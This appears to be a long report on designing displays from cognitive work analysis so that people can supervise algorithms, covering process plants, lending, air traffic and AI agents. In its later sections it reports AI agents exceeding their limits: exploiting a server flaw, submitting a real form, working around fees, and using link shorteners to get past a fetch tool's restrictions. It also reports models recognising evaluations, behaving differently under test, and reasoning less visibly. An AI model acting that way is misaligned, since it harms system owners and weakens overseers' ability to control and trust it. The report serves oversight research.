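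If a controller runs the heater, the designer also needs to know the controller's purpose and inputs. With the faulty thermometer, for example, a display could show the 38 °C implied by the energy balance beside the measured 40 °C, so the operator would see that they disagree.

The analysis identifies what a display should show, but the designer still has to invent the graphics. One designer could make a clear display from the same model that another uses to make a confusing one. An experiment with a finished display therefore tests the graphic design as well as the analysis.

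### What a predictive controller has left to work with

Refineries and chemical plants often use model predictive control, which manages many variables at once. At regular intervals, such as every minute, one program calculates the best steady state the plant can reach within its limits. Another program plans how to get there smoothly, perhaps calculating 60 to 120 future moves for a single variable. The controller generally makes one of these moves, discards the rest and calculates again. An operator can't follow all this, but she has to set the limits and notice when the controller isn't working well.

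Guerlain, Jamieson and colleagues (2002), in *The MPC elucidator*, designed a display for these operators. They found that the existing displays, which spread tables of numbers over several pages, supported monitoring, diagnosis and control poorly. They used cognitive task analysis rather than cognitive work analysis, combined with principles for showing relationships graphically and organising the screen, so their work shows another way to approach a similar problem.

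A patent document from the same period, *Multivariable Process Matrix Display and Methods Regarding Same* (2001), describes a display for this kind of controller in detail. The controller can change manipulated variables, such as valves, to keep controlled variables, such as temperatures, within limits. It can measure disturbances, such as the outside air temperature, but not change them.

The display is built around a matrix of the effects that manipulated variables have on controlled ones. Such tables already existed, but mainly process engineers used them, not operators. The new display adds a small gauge for each variable, which shows its current value against its limits. A matrix for the water tank might contain these effects:

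| | Opening the inflow valve | Turning up the heater |
|---|---|---|
| Water level | Rises | No change |
| Water temperature | Falls | Rises |

An operator can see from the matrix that the heater cannot correct a low water level. This also follows from the mass and energy balances, so the matrix contains some of the information an analyst would place at the abstract function level.

The patent also proposes an indicator that compares the number of manipulated variables the controller still has available with the number of controlled variables that have a fixed target or have reached or passed a limit. Suppose the tank's controller uses two manipulated variables, the inflow valve and the heater, to keep two controlled variables, the level and the temperature, on target. Then demand rises to 7 kg/s. Heating that much water to 40 °C would take about 878 kW, but the heater can supply only 800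 kW.

Once the heater reaches its maximum, the controller has only one variable left to adjust to meet two targets. If it keeps the level steady, the water cools to about 37 °C. The operator can see from the indicator that waiting will not solve the problem. She has to accept cooler water or limit the supply to about 6.4 kg/s.

She has learned the controller's limits without following its calculations. But the effects in the matrix come from the controller's own model of the plant, so if a valve has started to stick since engineers built that model, the matrix and the controller will both be wrong.

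Guerlain and colleagues conclude that good design can make advanced automation much simpler to operate and easier to understand. They present their work as a design case study, which is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment. The idea seems to have spread slowly. *Data Visualization for Large-Scale, Industrial Model Predictive Controllers* (Lim, Elnawawi and colleagues, 2023) still described the industry's tools as awkward, static tables and recommended interactive heatmaps.

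### Domain knowledge for inexperienced lenders

The experiments closest to the bank's problem are in Dikmen's (2022) doctoral thesis, *A Cognitive Work Analysis Approach to Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, which Catherine Burns supervised. Dikmen argued that existing explanation methods ignore users' domain experience and don't support people who have little of it. The thesis uses work domain analysis to identify where knowledge of lending could improve an explanation.

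The first study asked 100 people online how they perceived an AI system in a credit-approval setting. Adding domain knowledge to the explanations improved some of these perceptions, although the results also depended on the context. Perceptions are only indirect evidence about supervision, because a credit officer may like an explanation and still sign off on a wrong refusal.

In the second study, 60 people made investment decisions in a simulation of peer-to-peer lending, in which individuals lend to other individuals through a website. The participants were not experts. Each had an AI assistant, and there were three conditions:

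| Condition | Access to domain knowledge |
|---|---|
| Separate display | On a display apart from the AI assistant |
| Embedded | Inside the AI assistant |
| Comparison | None |

The domain knowledge came from expert decision makers. For instance, an expert might know that a borrower who already spends 45% of his income on debts is a poor risk despite a good payment record. An inexperienced investor who knows this has a reason to question an assistant that recommends the loan. She would have less reason if she saw only that the payment record had raised the borrower's score.

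People with access to domain knowledge relied less on the assistant when it was wrong. This result is the most relevant to supervisors, whose job includes catching such errors. The two published summaries disagree about how these participants performed and how they viewed the assistant. According to Dikmen, they also performed better, and domain knowledge had little effect on how they perceived the AI. *The effects of domain knowledge on trust in explainable AI* (2022), which Dikmen wrote with Burns, reports that their overall investing performance did not change and that they trusted the assistant less.

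Both statements about performance could be true if they refer to different measures, such as success on the loans where the assistant was wrong and success on all the loans. People can catch more of the assistant's errors without improving the overall result. For example, suppose the assistant gives advice on 20 loans and is right about 15, and that anyone who rejects its advice does the opposite.

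| | Correct advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without domain knowledge | 14 of 15 | 4 of 5 | 14 + 1 = 15 |
| With domain knowledge | 12 of 15 | 2 of 5 | 12 + 3 = 15 |

The investor with domain knowledge avoids two more of the assistant's mistakes, but she also rejects two more pieces of good advice. A general loss of trust in the assistant could produce this pattern. A bank that tests a display should therefore count both kinds of error and weigh their costs, since two avoided defaults may save more money than two missed loans lose.

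Dikmen also interviewed the participants and found that they fitted the assistant into their decisions in several ways. Dikmen then combined the interviews with the measurements using decision ladders and information flow maps, which come from the later phases of cognitive work analysis. These helped to account for the results, while the first phase had supplied the idea for the explanations.

### Ten analysts and an illegal gun

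Pan, the conversational agent for criminal investigations, shows its users the goals and limits of each search. In *The Impact of System Transparency on Analytical Reasoning*, Hepenstal, Zhang and Wong (2023) tested whether this helps professionals. They recruited ten intelligence analysts from the British police, National Crime Agency, military and prison service. All had worked full-time for at least three years in a role involving network analysis.

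The analysts had to work out who owned a phone that had exchanged a message with a known criminal's phone about buying a gun. The case was based on a real investigation, and the evidence did not prove any single answer. All ten analysts saw Pan's answers as a network of people, phones and organisations. Five of them could also read descriptions of how Pan had searched. Because of the pandemic, the analysts worked by video call and told a researcher what to ask Pan.

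When an analyst asked for "connections", Pan looked for the shortest path between two items, but only up to three steps. One analyst with access to the descriptions first assumed that if Pan found no path, none existed, but corrected the mistake after reading about the limit and began to ask about other routes. An analyst without the descriptions assumed that Pan had retrieved every indirect link, and so ruled out an important potential suspect.

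The researchers recorded what the analysts said and counted remarks that showed understanding or misunderstanding. They also counted gaps of more than three minutes between questions. They converted all the counts to rates per ten minutes and compared the two groups.

| Measure | Result with the descriptions | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding of Pan | Higher | 0.042 |
| Misunderstanding of Pan | Lower | 0.005 |
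| Long delays | Fewer | 0.009 |
| Understanding of the case | No significant difference | 0.485 |
| Misunderstanding of the case | No significant difference | 0.364 |

The analysts with the descriptions also reached a hypothesis sooner. All five analysts without the descriptions misunderstood Pan at some point, and all the long delays after the first six minutes were theirs.

With five people in each group, one unusual analyst can change an average considerably. The tests were also one-sided. Two-sided tests would roughly double the p-values, so the results for misunderstanding and delays would still be significant, but the result for understanding Pan would not. People who can read about a search limit should be expected to make fewer mistakes about it. The delays and the discarded suspect are more informative because they concern the investigation itself. Still, all ten analysts ended with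 a plausible hypothesis that the data supported, so the study doesn't show that the descriptions led to more correct conclusions.

Hepenstal and colleagues acknowledge that they used one scenario and that analysts had little time to learn how Pan behaves. An analyst who used Pan every day might discover the three-step limit without a description, or might keep missing links for years.

The study supports describing an algorithm's goals and limits to professionals in terms they use at work. It gives less support to the abstraction hierarchy, because Pan's descriptions were not based on it.

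### Wrong advice in air traffic control

Researchers at Delft University of Technology used an abstraction hierarchy to design the solution space diagram, a display for air traffic controllers. Controllers have to keep aircraft at the same height at least 5 nautical miles apart. The diagram shows which combinations of speed and direction will keep a chosen aircraft at least that far from the others.

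Suppose aircraft A is flying north at 240 knots. Aircraft B is 30 nautical miles further north and 30 miles to the east, and is flying west at 240 knots. Both will reach the same point in seven and a half minutes. To find the speeds that avoid this, the program subtracts B's velocity from A's, which gives A's motion as seen from B. If x and y are B's distances east and north of A, and u and v are the eastward and northward parts of that relative motion, the aircraft will pass at a distance of:

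closest distance = |xv − yu| / √(u² + v²)

Now u and v are both 240, so the closest distance is zero. If A slows to 180 knots, v falls to 180 and the distance becomes |30 × 180 − 30 × 240| / 300, or 6 miles, which is safe.

The program calculates all the combinations of speed and direction that would bring A too close to B and draws them as a triangular conflict zone. Each nearby aircraft adds a zone, and the remaining space contains the safe options. The diagram leaves the choice to the controller, who might slow A down to keep it on its route or turn it to keep its speed.

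The display uses the positions that aircraft broadcast, and field studies have found that these can differ from radar positions by up to 7.5 miles. Suppose B's broadcast position is 7.5 miles behind its true position. The program then places B 37.5 miles to the east and calculates that A will pass 5.3 miles from it. A's current course looks just safe, although the aircraft are going to collide. Any advice that a program calculates from the same data will contain the same error.

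A controller can detect the error by comparing the diagram with the radar screen, because the conflict zone points towards the broadcast position, about 6° away from where radar shows B. In heavy traffic, however, she may not know which zone belongs to which aircraft. The researchers therefore made the means-ends links visible by highlighting an aircraft when the controller clicked on its zone, and highlighting a zone when she moved the cursor over its aircraft.

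They tested this with 16 students and staff from their own department, who knew the display well but had never worked as controllers. Only eight had the highlighting. Everyone supervised a computer that occasionally proposed a new course or speed. They had 30 seconds to accept or reject each proposal, and the computer carried it out if they did nothing. In some scenarios, one aircraft broadcast a position 7.5 miles behind its true one, which made three of the four proposals wrong.

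In the more complex traffic, significantly more people with the highlighting identified the faulty aircraft and explained the fault (p = 0.046). But they were not significantly better at rejecting wrong advice, which both groups often accepted. In the simpler traffic with a fault, people with the highlighting took longer to respond and inspected more diagrams, the opposite of what the researchers had expected.

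The researchers traced much of this to an unexpected strategy. Participants could control an aircraft by hand only after the computer gave advice about it. Ten of the 16 used the accept and reject buttons mainly to gain control, then changed the course themselves. The "accept" button was above the "reject" button, which may have made accepting more common. Accepting advice therefore did not always mean agreeing with it. A bank that counts how often its officers click "agree" could misread their judgement in the same way.

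The participants also had to work out how to use the highlighting. Clicking on the zones nearest the proposed course was the quickest way to find a suspect aircraft, but only three participants discovered this. Two of them rejected most of the wrong advice. Training might have helped the others, though two people are too few to show that the method caused their success.

The experiment also exposed a trade-off in displays that show every safe option. They help a supervisor judge the computer's proposal, but they also show her alternatives she may prefer. These are useful when the computer is wrong, but when it is right, she may spend time replacing a good solution with another, and air traffic becomes harder to coordinate if every controller does this.

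### The earlier experiments on water tanks

Most of the evidence for ecological interface design comes from older experiments in which people ran a simulated plant largely by hand. In the 1990s, Christoffersen, Hunter and Vicente had six people operate a version of DURESS, the two-tank simulation, regularly for about six months. Three used a display of the equipment and its settings, and the other three used an ecological display that also showed the mass and energy balances. The second group generally managed faults better.

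Reising and Sanderson obtained similar results when they compared an ecological display with a conventional diagram of pipes and instruments, and varied how many sensors the plant had. People diagnosed failures best with the ecological display and a full set of sensors. This partly answered a worry that operators would trust an attractive display even when its data came from faulty instruments.

Ham and Yoon compared three ecological displays for the cooling system of a nuclear plant. Operators performed significantly better when the display explicitly linked generalised functions to abstract functions. Burns varied how closely a display placed related information in space and time. People noticed faults fastest when the display had little integration, but diagnosed them fastest and most accurately when it had the most.

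These experiments are why researchers expected such displays to help people supervise algorithms. They are less direct evidence that the displays do help, because the participants were adjusting valves and heaters themselves. A supervisor who has been watching an algorithm for an hour first has to work out what should happen next, which someone who has just opened a valve already knows.

### Better information or just more of it?

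In several of these studies, one group had more useful information than the other. If that group did better, we can conclude that the information helped, but not that cognitive work analysis was needed to find it. The table separates these studies from those that gave both groups the same data.

| Study | What only one group had | Could extra information explain the result? |
|---|---|---|
| Dikmen, lending | Expert knowledge of lending | Yes |
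| Hepenstal and colleagues | Goals and limits of Pan's searches | Yes |
| Six-month DURESS study | Mass and energy balances | Yes |
| Delft air traffic study | Highlighting of links | No |
| Burns's study of integration | Related information close together | No |

Defenders of the method could reasonably reply that the purpose of the analysis is to choose the right information. A designer who has never thought about the energy balance will not put it on the screen. But an experienced engineer might have suggested it in an afternoon, with much less work than a full work domain analysis. A few interviews with expert lenders might also have supplied the knowledge that Dikmen gave to investors.

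The Delft and Burns experiments are better tests of the links, and they suggest that showing how items relate helps with diagnosis. The Delft result is weak, though, because its p-value of 0.046 is just below the usual threshold. The researchers also tested many measures, so one or two significant differences could have arisen by chance.

Dialogue systems can also supply domain knowledge. In an initial trial, people could discuss an AI's prediction with a program that presented domain knowledge as arguments. They tended to evaluate the AI's performance more effectively when this knowledge was available. The designers used methods from computational argumentation, which suggests that domain knowledge can be useful without an abstraction hierarchy.

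None of the experiments described here compared a display based on cognitive work analysis with one designed equally carefully using another method. The older studies mainly used conventional plant diagrams for comparison. One experiment on road traffic management compared two ecological displays, one of which also followed the proximity compatibility principle, a rule that information people must combine should appear close together. People completed the task faster with that display. This result shows that ecological displays can be improved, but not whether ecological design works better than other methods.

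A fair comparison would give two design teams the same algorithm, experts, budget and time. One team would use cognitive work analysis, and the other might use cognitive task analysis, as Guerlain and colleagues did. Supervisors would then use the displays on the same cases, including faults that neither team knew about, because work domain analysis is meant mainly for unforeseen events.

### Can novices stand in for professionals?

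Dikmen's thesis was about helping non-experts, and its participants were non-experts. The result applies less directly to a credit officer, who probably already knows that a heavily indebted borrower is a poor risk. Showing her what expert lenders know might add little. She is more likely to lack knowledge of the algorithm, such as which customers' data the bank used to train it.

Hepenstal and colleagues gave some of their professional analysts this second kind of information. All the analysts understood the case, but those without the descriptions misunderstood the search. This suggests that a display for professionals should concentrate on the algorithm's limits, and that one for novices should also explain the domain. The study had only ten analysts using one program, so it can't establish this as a general rule.

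Experience can also make a new display harder to use. An air traffic controller with 20 years' practice has her own ways of judging a conflict and may find a screen full of triangles distracting. Students have fewer habits to give up, but they may never have seen a real sensor failure, so they may be slower to suspect one.

A display also doesn't necessarily teach people skills they can use without it. In another air traffic study, students trained with an ecological display performed about as well overall in the final sessions as students trained by instruction. The ecological group reasoned more from rules and underlying principles, even after the researchers removed the display, but reasoning this way took more effort.

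Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment by the university's Tian Lu, in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when Lu encouraged them to evaluate the AI's recommendations critically than when they accepted them automatically. Such encouragement is much cheaper than redesigning a screen, so any trial of an ecological display in a bank should include a group of officers who keep the old screen but receive the same encouragement. Otherwise the bank could credit the display with an improvement that came from the encouragement.

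### How do ordinary AI explanations compare?

Displays from cognitive work analysis would not need strong evidence to be worth trying if ordinary explanations clearly failed, but the findings on those are mixed. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, asked 288 people online to approve or reject eight loan applications. Some had no AI, and some saw its recommendation without an explanation. The rest saw one of four kinds:

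| Kind of explanation | Invented example for a refused applicant |
|---|---|
| Example-based | Three similar applicants missed payments. |
| Feature-based | A short time at his address counted most against him. |
| Rule-based | The model refuses applicants with low income and high debt. |
| Counterfactual | It would have approved him if he had asked for €2,000 less. |

Feature-based explanations, the family that includes SHAP, did not improve people's accuracy compared with the other conditions. Counterfactual explanations improved overall accuracy. When the AI was right, they also made people more likely to follow it and reduced their mental effort.

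People found the counterfactual explanations harder to understand, even though they made better decisions with them. Studies that only ask users what they think of an explanation, including Dikmen's first one, may therefore misjudge how much it helps. Explanations also differ in which errors they prevent. In the study by Cau and Spano, counterfactuals helped people accept correct advice, whereas domain knowledge made Dikmen's investors less likely to follow wrong advice. A supervisor needs help with both, so the two kinds of information might complement each other.

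High reported confidence also made people more likely to follow the AI, with or without an explanation. If a designer adds a work domain display to an overconfident model, a confidence figure of 98% may influence people more than the rest of the display.

In *Effects of Explanations in Human-AI Interaction*, Reinhard and colleagues (2026) reviewed 107 experiments with users and concluded that it remains unclear how explanations affect people's perceptions and behaviour and, through them, real-world outcomes. Research on ecological displays has the same gap. Dikmen measured reliance on wrong advice and the Delft group measured diagnosis, but the outcomes a bank ultimately wants are fewer bad loans and fewer unfair refusals.

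Studies of ordinary explanations do have larger samples. Britain's financial regulator, the FCA, tested online whether different kinds of explanation help consumers recognise mistaken credit decisions (*Credit where credit is due*, 2025). It calculated that it needed 8,860 participants in four groups to detect a difference of five percentage points. A study with 20 people in each of two groups and one yes-or-no question could reliably detect only a difference of about 39 points or more, such as 50% against 89%.

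Dikmen's 60 participants each made more than one decision, which makes the lending study more sensitive than if each had made only one. But small studies can easily miss a modest benefit, and those that find a significant one tend to overestimate its size. The lack of improvement in investing performance is therefore not good evidence that domain knowledge has no effect on it.

Designers can combine the two approaches. Besides the occupation-classifier dashboard, Obolonkova (2025) and Wong have proposed a conceptual framework that places ordinary explanations of a model's output inside an ecological interface. For the bank, the interface might show that recent credit applications added five points to a farmer's estimated risk, next to a note that the bank trained the model mainly on people with monthly salaries. The officer could then ask whether the applications were a sign of financial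 trouble or the farmer's usual way of paying for seed in spring.

A trial could assign credit officers to see the score alone, the score with feature attributions, the score with information from a work domain analysis, or all three together. It should include cases where the model is right and cases where it is wrong, and follow the real loans long enough to see who repays. Refused applicants are harder to assess because the bank can't find out whether they would have repaid unless it lends to some of them anyway.

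## Does the description match what a learned model does?

A trial could show that a display helps credit officers without showing that it describes the scoring model correctly. The part of the display based on work domain analysis states what the bank wants the model to do. The model may do something else that gives similar results on most applications, and an officer who relied on the display would then have a clear but mistaken idea of how the model works.

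### From a designer's reason to a hypothesis

This objection starts from the definition of a means-ends link, in which the lower item serves the upper one. In the water tank, the heater is linked to the heating function above it because an engineer put it there to warm the water. Anyone who doubts the link can check it by asking the engineer, reading the drawings or switching the heater off.

A trained model is made differently. The bank's developers choose past applications and a measure of error, and a program adjusts the model's weights until its predictions fit the records. Nobody assigns a function to any particular weight. One set of weights might track people's ability to repay, while another tracks a proxy, something that tends to accompany that ability. If both fit the records equally well, nothing in training favours the first. An analyst who draws a line from the trained model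 up to "judging ability to repay" is therefore stating a hypothesis, although the line looks the same as the one drawn for the heater.

Suppose the bank's staff used to ask for a guarantor, who promises to pay if the borrower doesn't, only when they doubted an applicant. Of 1,000 past borrowers, 200 had a guarantor, and 40 of those (20%) missed a payment, as did 32 (4%) of the other 800. A model can learn from these records to treat a guarantor as a sign of risk, and its predictions will be accurate as long as the staff keep to their habit. If the bank then asks every applicant for a guarantor, a model that relied on this sign alone would put everyone's risk at 20%, although the rate for all 1,000 borrowers was 7.2%. The hierarchy would show the guarantor as a means of limiting losses, which is correct for lending but the opposite of how the model treats a guarantor.

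The objection casts doubt only on the links between the trained model and the functions it is meant to perform. The links among the upper levels still hold, because judging risk helps to limit losses whether an officer or a model does it. Links to engineered parts can also be wrong if an engineer changes a part and nobody updates the diagram, but the analyst can at least compare the part with the designer's reason for it.

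A defender might argue that parts can have functions without a designer. Pumping blood is the heart's function because natural selection favoured animals whose hearts did so, and training likewise keeps weights that reduce error. By that reasoning, the guarantor proxy is a real function of the model, because it reduced error on the bank's records, and the hierarchy lists the wrong function.

### A sentence that changed the answers

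*Circuits Updates* (2025), from the AI company Anthropic, documents a case in which the company's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku relied on a misleading cue. Researchers gave the model 129 questions with two possible answers each, and it answered all of them correctly. They then added a sentence to each question suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer, which had no bearing on which answer was correct. Accuracy fell to 48.1% (62 of 129), about what guessing would achieve.

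Developers may well want a model to withhold dangerous information, but if it gives a wrong letter instead of refusing, the user may think she has an answer. A hierarchy that listed "answering factual questions" as a function of this model would have been right about the plain questions but only half of the others. A hospital pharmacist who mentioned a patient's threats before asking which of two drugs was more toxic might be told the wrong one, if the model reacted to her sentence as it did to those in the experiment.

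The researchers also looked for the cause inside the model. A language model uses a mechanism called attention to draw on earlier words when it produces the next one. Internal features that respond to harm interacted with a feature associated with refusal, and together they reduced the model's attention to the correct option. When the researchers turned down only the refusal feature, accuracy rose to 93%. Anthropic describes this work as preliminary, but the intervention is better evidence than a correlation because changing the feature changed the answers.

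### Checking the links against behaviour

One reply to the objection is to test each link in the hierarchy against the model's behaviour. The bank could resubmit old applications with and without a guarantor, leaving everything else the same. If the model treats a guarantor as the hierarchy describes, adding one should not raise the estimated risk. A credit officer could propose this test without knowing how the model works. Scenario mapping, which analysts use to validate the grid, can't replace this test because it compares the grid with people's reasoning rather than with the model's behaviour.

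Passing such a test gives limited assurance. If n independent test cases produce no failure, the highest failure rate p that is still reasonably compatible with that result, at the usual 95% confidence, comes from:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

With 300 cases, p is about 1%, so a bank that scores 50,000 applications a year could still misjudge up to 500 of them. The calculation also holds only if future applications resemble the test cases, and they no longer will once the bank changes its policy on guarantors.

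Another assumption is that testing the model doesn't change its behaviour. Neel Nanda, whose team at Google DeepMind studies the internal workings of AI models, recounts in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* what happened when Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour its developers did not want. The model scored 0%, but it had recognised that it was being tested. The researchers compared its internal activity for prompts such as "you're in a test" and "you are talking to a real user". They subtracted the difference, which apparently stopped the model from treating the evaluation as a test, and could then try to measure its behaviour again.

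A language model that reads whole documents can recognise a test, so a perfect result may confirm a link only for situations that look like tests. A scoring model that receives a row of figures is unlikely to have this problem.

### Looking inside the model

Interpretability research, which studies a model's internal workings, offers a more direct check. Nanda found that sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into many separate features, were good at suggesting explanations that nobody had expected. Simpler methods worked better when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change. An analyst could therefore use a simpler method to test whether the bank's model represents something in her hierarchy, such as income, and an autoencoder to look for things she had left out, such as the old habit with guarantors.

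Researchers can also translate a language model's internal activity into ordinary text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) uses two copies of the model under study. One copy turns a list of internal numbers into a description, and the other estimates the numbers from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for close estimates. The descriptions became more informative during training, and in an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 they revealed cases where the model internally represented that it was being evaluated but its output did not mention it.

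This could help with models that recognise tests. However, the training doesn't explicitly reward faithful descriptions, so a fluent description may be wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore confirmed their audit findings with independent methods. A supervisor who sees only the text has no such confirmation, and may trust the description more than a table of numbers because it is easier to read.

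An analyst also can't safely copy a network's internal connections into a hierarchy. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, examined strong connections that are irrelevant or even harmful to a model's behaviour. Such a connection can join two components that never act together on real data, and so suggest a function that doesn't exist. The study used a single-layer model because it was small enough to examine closely. A larger model would have more connections, giving an analyst more chances to mistake a misleading one for a means-ends link.

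According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to understand neural networks fully and now favours research likely to help with safety within 18 months.

Supervisors can often read the reasoning that a language model writes down before it answers, but Lindsey also points out that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey thinks this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy tools that inspect a model's internal activity directly. For now, an interpretability finding is a good reason to doubt a link and can support one that has also passed behavioural tests, but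 it is not enough to establish a link by itself.

### Building from functions people already understand

Designers could avoid part of the problem by giving each AI program a function narrow enough for people to understand. *Avoiding Black Box Problems by Assigning an Active Role to Humans* (Dettling, Hamouche and colleagues, 2026) proposes such programs, which it calls primitives, for AI4REALNET, an EU-funded project on AI for railways, electricity grids and air traffic. A human controller sets priorities, chooses strategies and directs the primitives, which carry out the steps by themselves.

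They argue that supervising an autonomous AI normally exceeds human capabilities, both because people can't follow its reasoning and because they lose skill and alertness when they mostly watch. An explanation may make one proposal clearer, but the person still spends all day approving or rejecting proposals.

To find suitable primitives, an analyst interviews or observes people at work and arranges their goals, tasks and subtasks in a hierarchical task analysis. Starting with the smallest subtasks, she rates each as low, medium or high on three criteria. She keeps any unit that scores high on all three. If one doesn't, she moves up a level and rates the larger unit that contains it. The table shows how the criteria apply to two examples from railway control.

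| Criterion | "Identify trains affected by the disruption at X during period Y" | "Select the best rerouting strategy" |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity of purpose | Finds the trains that may need a new plan | "Best" could mean the least delay or the fewest cancellations |
| Process transparency | Compares planned routes with a place and a period | Combines several actions and trade-offs |
| Granularity | Produces a list that people or other programs can use | Takes over most of the controller's decision |

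The rule in the first example includes every train whose planned route crosses the affected section during the disruption. The rule is clear enough for a controller to find fault with it. Suppose the line is closed from 2 p.m. to 4 p.m. and a train due there at 1:50 is running 20 minutes late. It will arrive at 2:10, but a program that reads only the original timetable will leave it off the list. The controller can see that the program also needs current running times.

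Under these criteria, people must be able to follow how a primitive reaches its output, but they don't have to understand its internal mechanism. A primitive could therefore be a learned model that follows a proxy. People can still check its output, because a train is either affected or not. A "best" strategy is much harder to check, because nobody can rerun the same afternoon with a different strategy.

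The controller also has to manage combinations of primitives. Twenty primitives form 190 pairs, and any pair might interact in a way that neither program's description covers. Dettling and colleagues try to limit these interactions by requiring clear interfaces and no hidden side effects, and by rejecting units that would overload people. But dividing the work this way may exclude solutions that a more comprehensive system would find.

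Because their method relies on task analysis, the set may lack a function that controllers need in a disruption unlike any they described. Work domain analysis could suggest such functions. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025), which presents the project's wider framework, cites a work domain analysis that linked electricity grid equipment to high-level objectives. However, it organises the framework with a systems engineering method called ARCADIA. One of the framework's eight core functions is to monitor the AI's behaviour continuously for anomalies, which would still be necessary if a primitive had learned a proxy.

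Nobody has yet shown that controllers understand or manage primitives better than a single large system. Dettling and colleagues have set out the criteria and the method, and the project plans to build primitives and evaluate their performance and acceptance later. Measuring how often controllers notice a primitive's mistakes would also be useful, since people can accept a system without understanding it.

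### Agents without a single work domain

Primitives suit work that people can divide up in advance. A general-purpose agent is harder to describe because it works in whichever work domain its user chooses. It is typically a language model that plans its own steps and uses tools such as a web browser, and it might check a farmer's accounts and then write software. Obolonkova's occupation classifier is also a language model, but it has only one job, so one hierarchy can cover it.

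An analyst can still describe the agent's work in one workplace, for example by shading the functions it performs in the bank's model of lending. A new version of the agent won't change the purposes and criteria in the model, but it may change which functions should be shaded, and the links will need new evidence. If the bank uses an agent for six kinds of work, tests 30 links in each with 300 cases per link, and receives four new versions a year, it will need 6 × 30 × 300 × 4, or 216,000, test runs a year. Software can run the tests, but experts have to decide what counts as a correct result for each link.

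The domain's boundary is also less dependable. A scoring model can use only the data the bank supplies, while an agent with a browser might look up the farmer's relatives or his social media posts. If the analyst drew the boundary around the bank's records, her model of the domain would omit those sources and the privacy rules that apply to them.

A language model could reduce the work of the analysis by drafting entries and links from manuals and interviews. But manuals mostly describe what designers intended, so a draft based on them would repeat the intended functions, and someone would still have to test the links to the trained model. The language model might be more useful for suggesting other means of reaching an end, which analysts tend to miss.

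### Four kinds of workaround

Those unlisted means are the main difficulty in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), which describes four categories of action that Claude took during tests and everyday work inside the company. Some of the actions involved websites run by American federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic found that the cases had minimal real-world impact, and it withheld details partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in the sites.

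The table matches each category with a constraint that an analyst could have listed. It is an illustration made with knowledge of the incidents, so it doesn't show that work domain analysis would have predicted or prevented them.

| What Claude did | Constraint a hierarchy could have listed | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server | The law and the server's owner limit who may run commands | Functional purpose |
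| Submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have | Tests should not affect outsiders | Abstract function |
| Worked around a token or fee to reach data | Users need the owner's permission or must pay | Functional purpose |
| Used link-shortening services to get around limits in its fetch tool | The tool is meant to open only certain addresses | Physical function |

The first three constraints are ordinary conditions for using other people's computers, and an analyst might well have included them. The fourth is harder to record correctly. An agent uses a fetch tool to retrieve web pages, and a link-shortening service supplies a short address that redirects to a longer one. Anthropic did not describe the tool's limits in detail, but if it compared each address with a list of forbidden sites before opening it, a short address that redirected to a forbidden page would pass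 the check.

Physical function is supposed to cover what equipment can actually do. An analyst who copied "cannot open forbidden sites" from the tool's manual would have recorded what its designers intended rather than what it can do. This is the same mistake as assuming that the bank's model judges ability to repay, and analysts can make it even with an ordinary tool that engineers wrote line by line.

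A correct list would not have enforced the constraints either. Mass is conserved in a water system whether or not an analyst writes that down, but nothing comparable makes an agent comply with a website's conditions. A hierarchy is a description for people, and a supervisor who has read one can stop an action only if she sees the action in time and has the means to stop it. Developers could put the constraints in the agent's instructions, but would then depend on the agent to follow them.

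Earlier incidents give some reason to doubt that instructions are enough. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. In August, the UK AI Security Institute reported unauthorised actions by Claude Mythos 5 during its own tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to failures of operational security, motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. An agent that reasons this way could have the right constraint in its instructions and still find a reason why it doesn't apply. But the models in those tests were deliberately run without their usual cyber safeguards, and Anthropic considers the behaviour in the October report much less severe.

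After the October cases, Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). In a hierarchy, this removes a resource from the lower levels along with every link that runs through it, including links that no analyst had drawn. But these evaluations can no longer show how Claude behaves on live websites, where its users may want it to work.

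A hierarchy could still help engineers decide where they need such barriers. For each constraint, an analyst could record whether it depends on physics, software or only the agent's compliance, and then look for other ways the agent could reach the same end. An agent can try far more ways in an hour than an analyst can list, so a barrier that removes a resource is safer than one that blocks only the known routes to it.

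### Oversight as a work domain of its own

A supervisor can't wait for a model of everything an agent might do. Another option is to treat supervision as the work domain. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) is a useful starting point. Its framework came out of a 2025 seminar that brought together computing, psychology, philosophy and law. It also draws on Rasmussen's 1997 model of risk management, whose layers run from staff and managers up to regulators and government.

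Gaube and colleagues separate a task layer from an oversight layer. In their hospital example, the task is detecting acute bleeding in head scans. The task layer contains the AI tool, the radiologists who use it and the hospital's clinical protocols. The oversight layer contains a senior radiologist who audits diagnoses, a safety officer who watches for changes in the tool's performance, the software that supports them and the time they have for the work. The radiologists who use the tool are therefore part of what the senior radiologist oversees.

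The oversight layer may need to be divided into three types. Real-time oversight corrects single outputs, such as an error in one patient's report. Systemic oversight looks for patterns across many cases and may lead to retraining. Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties. An agent that finishes an action within seconds may leave no time for a person to correct it, so a large part of the human work will be systemic oversight.

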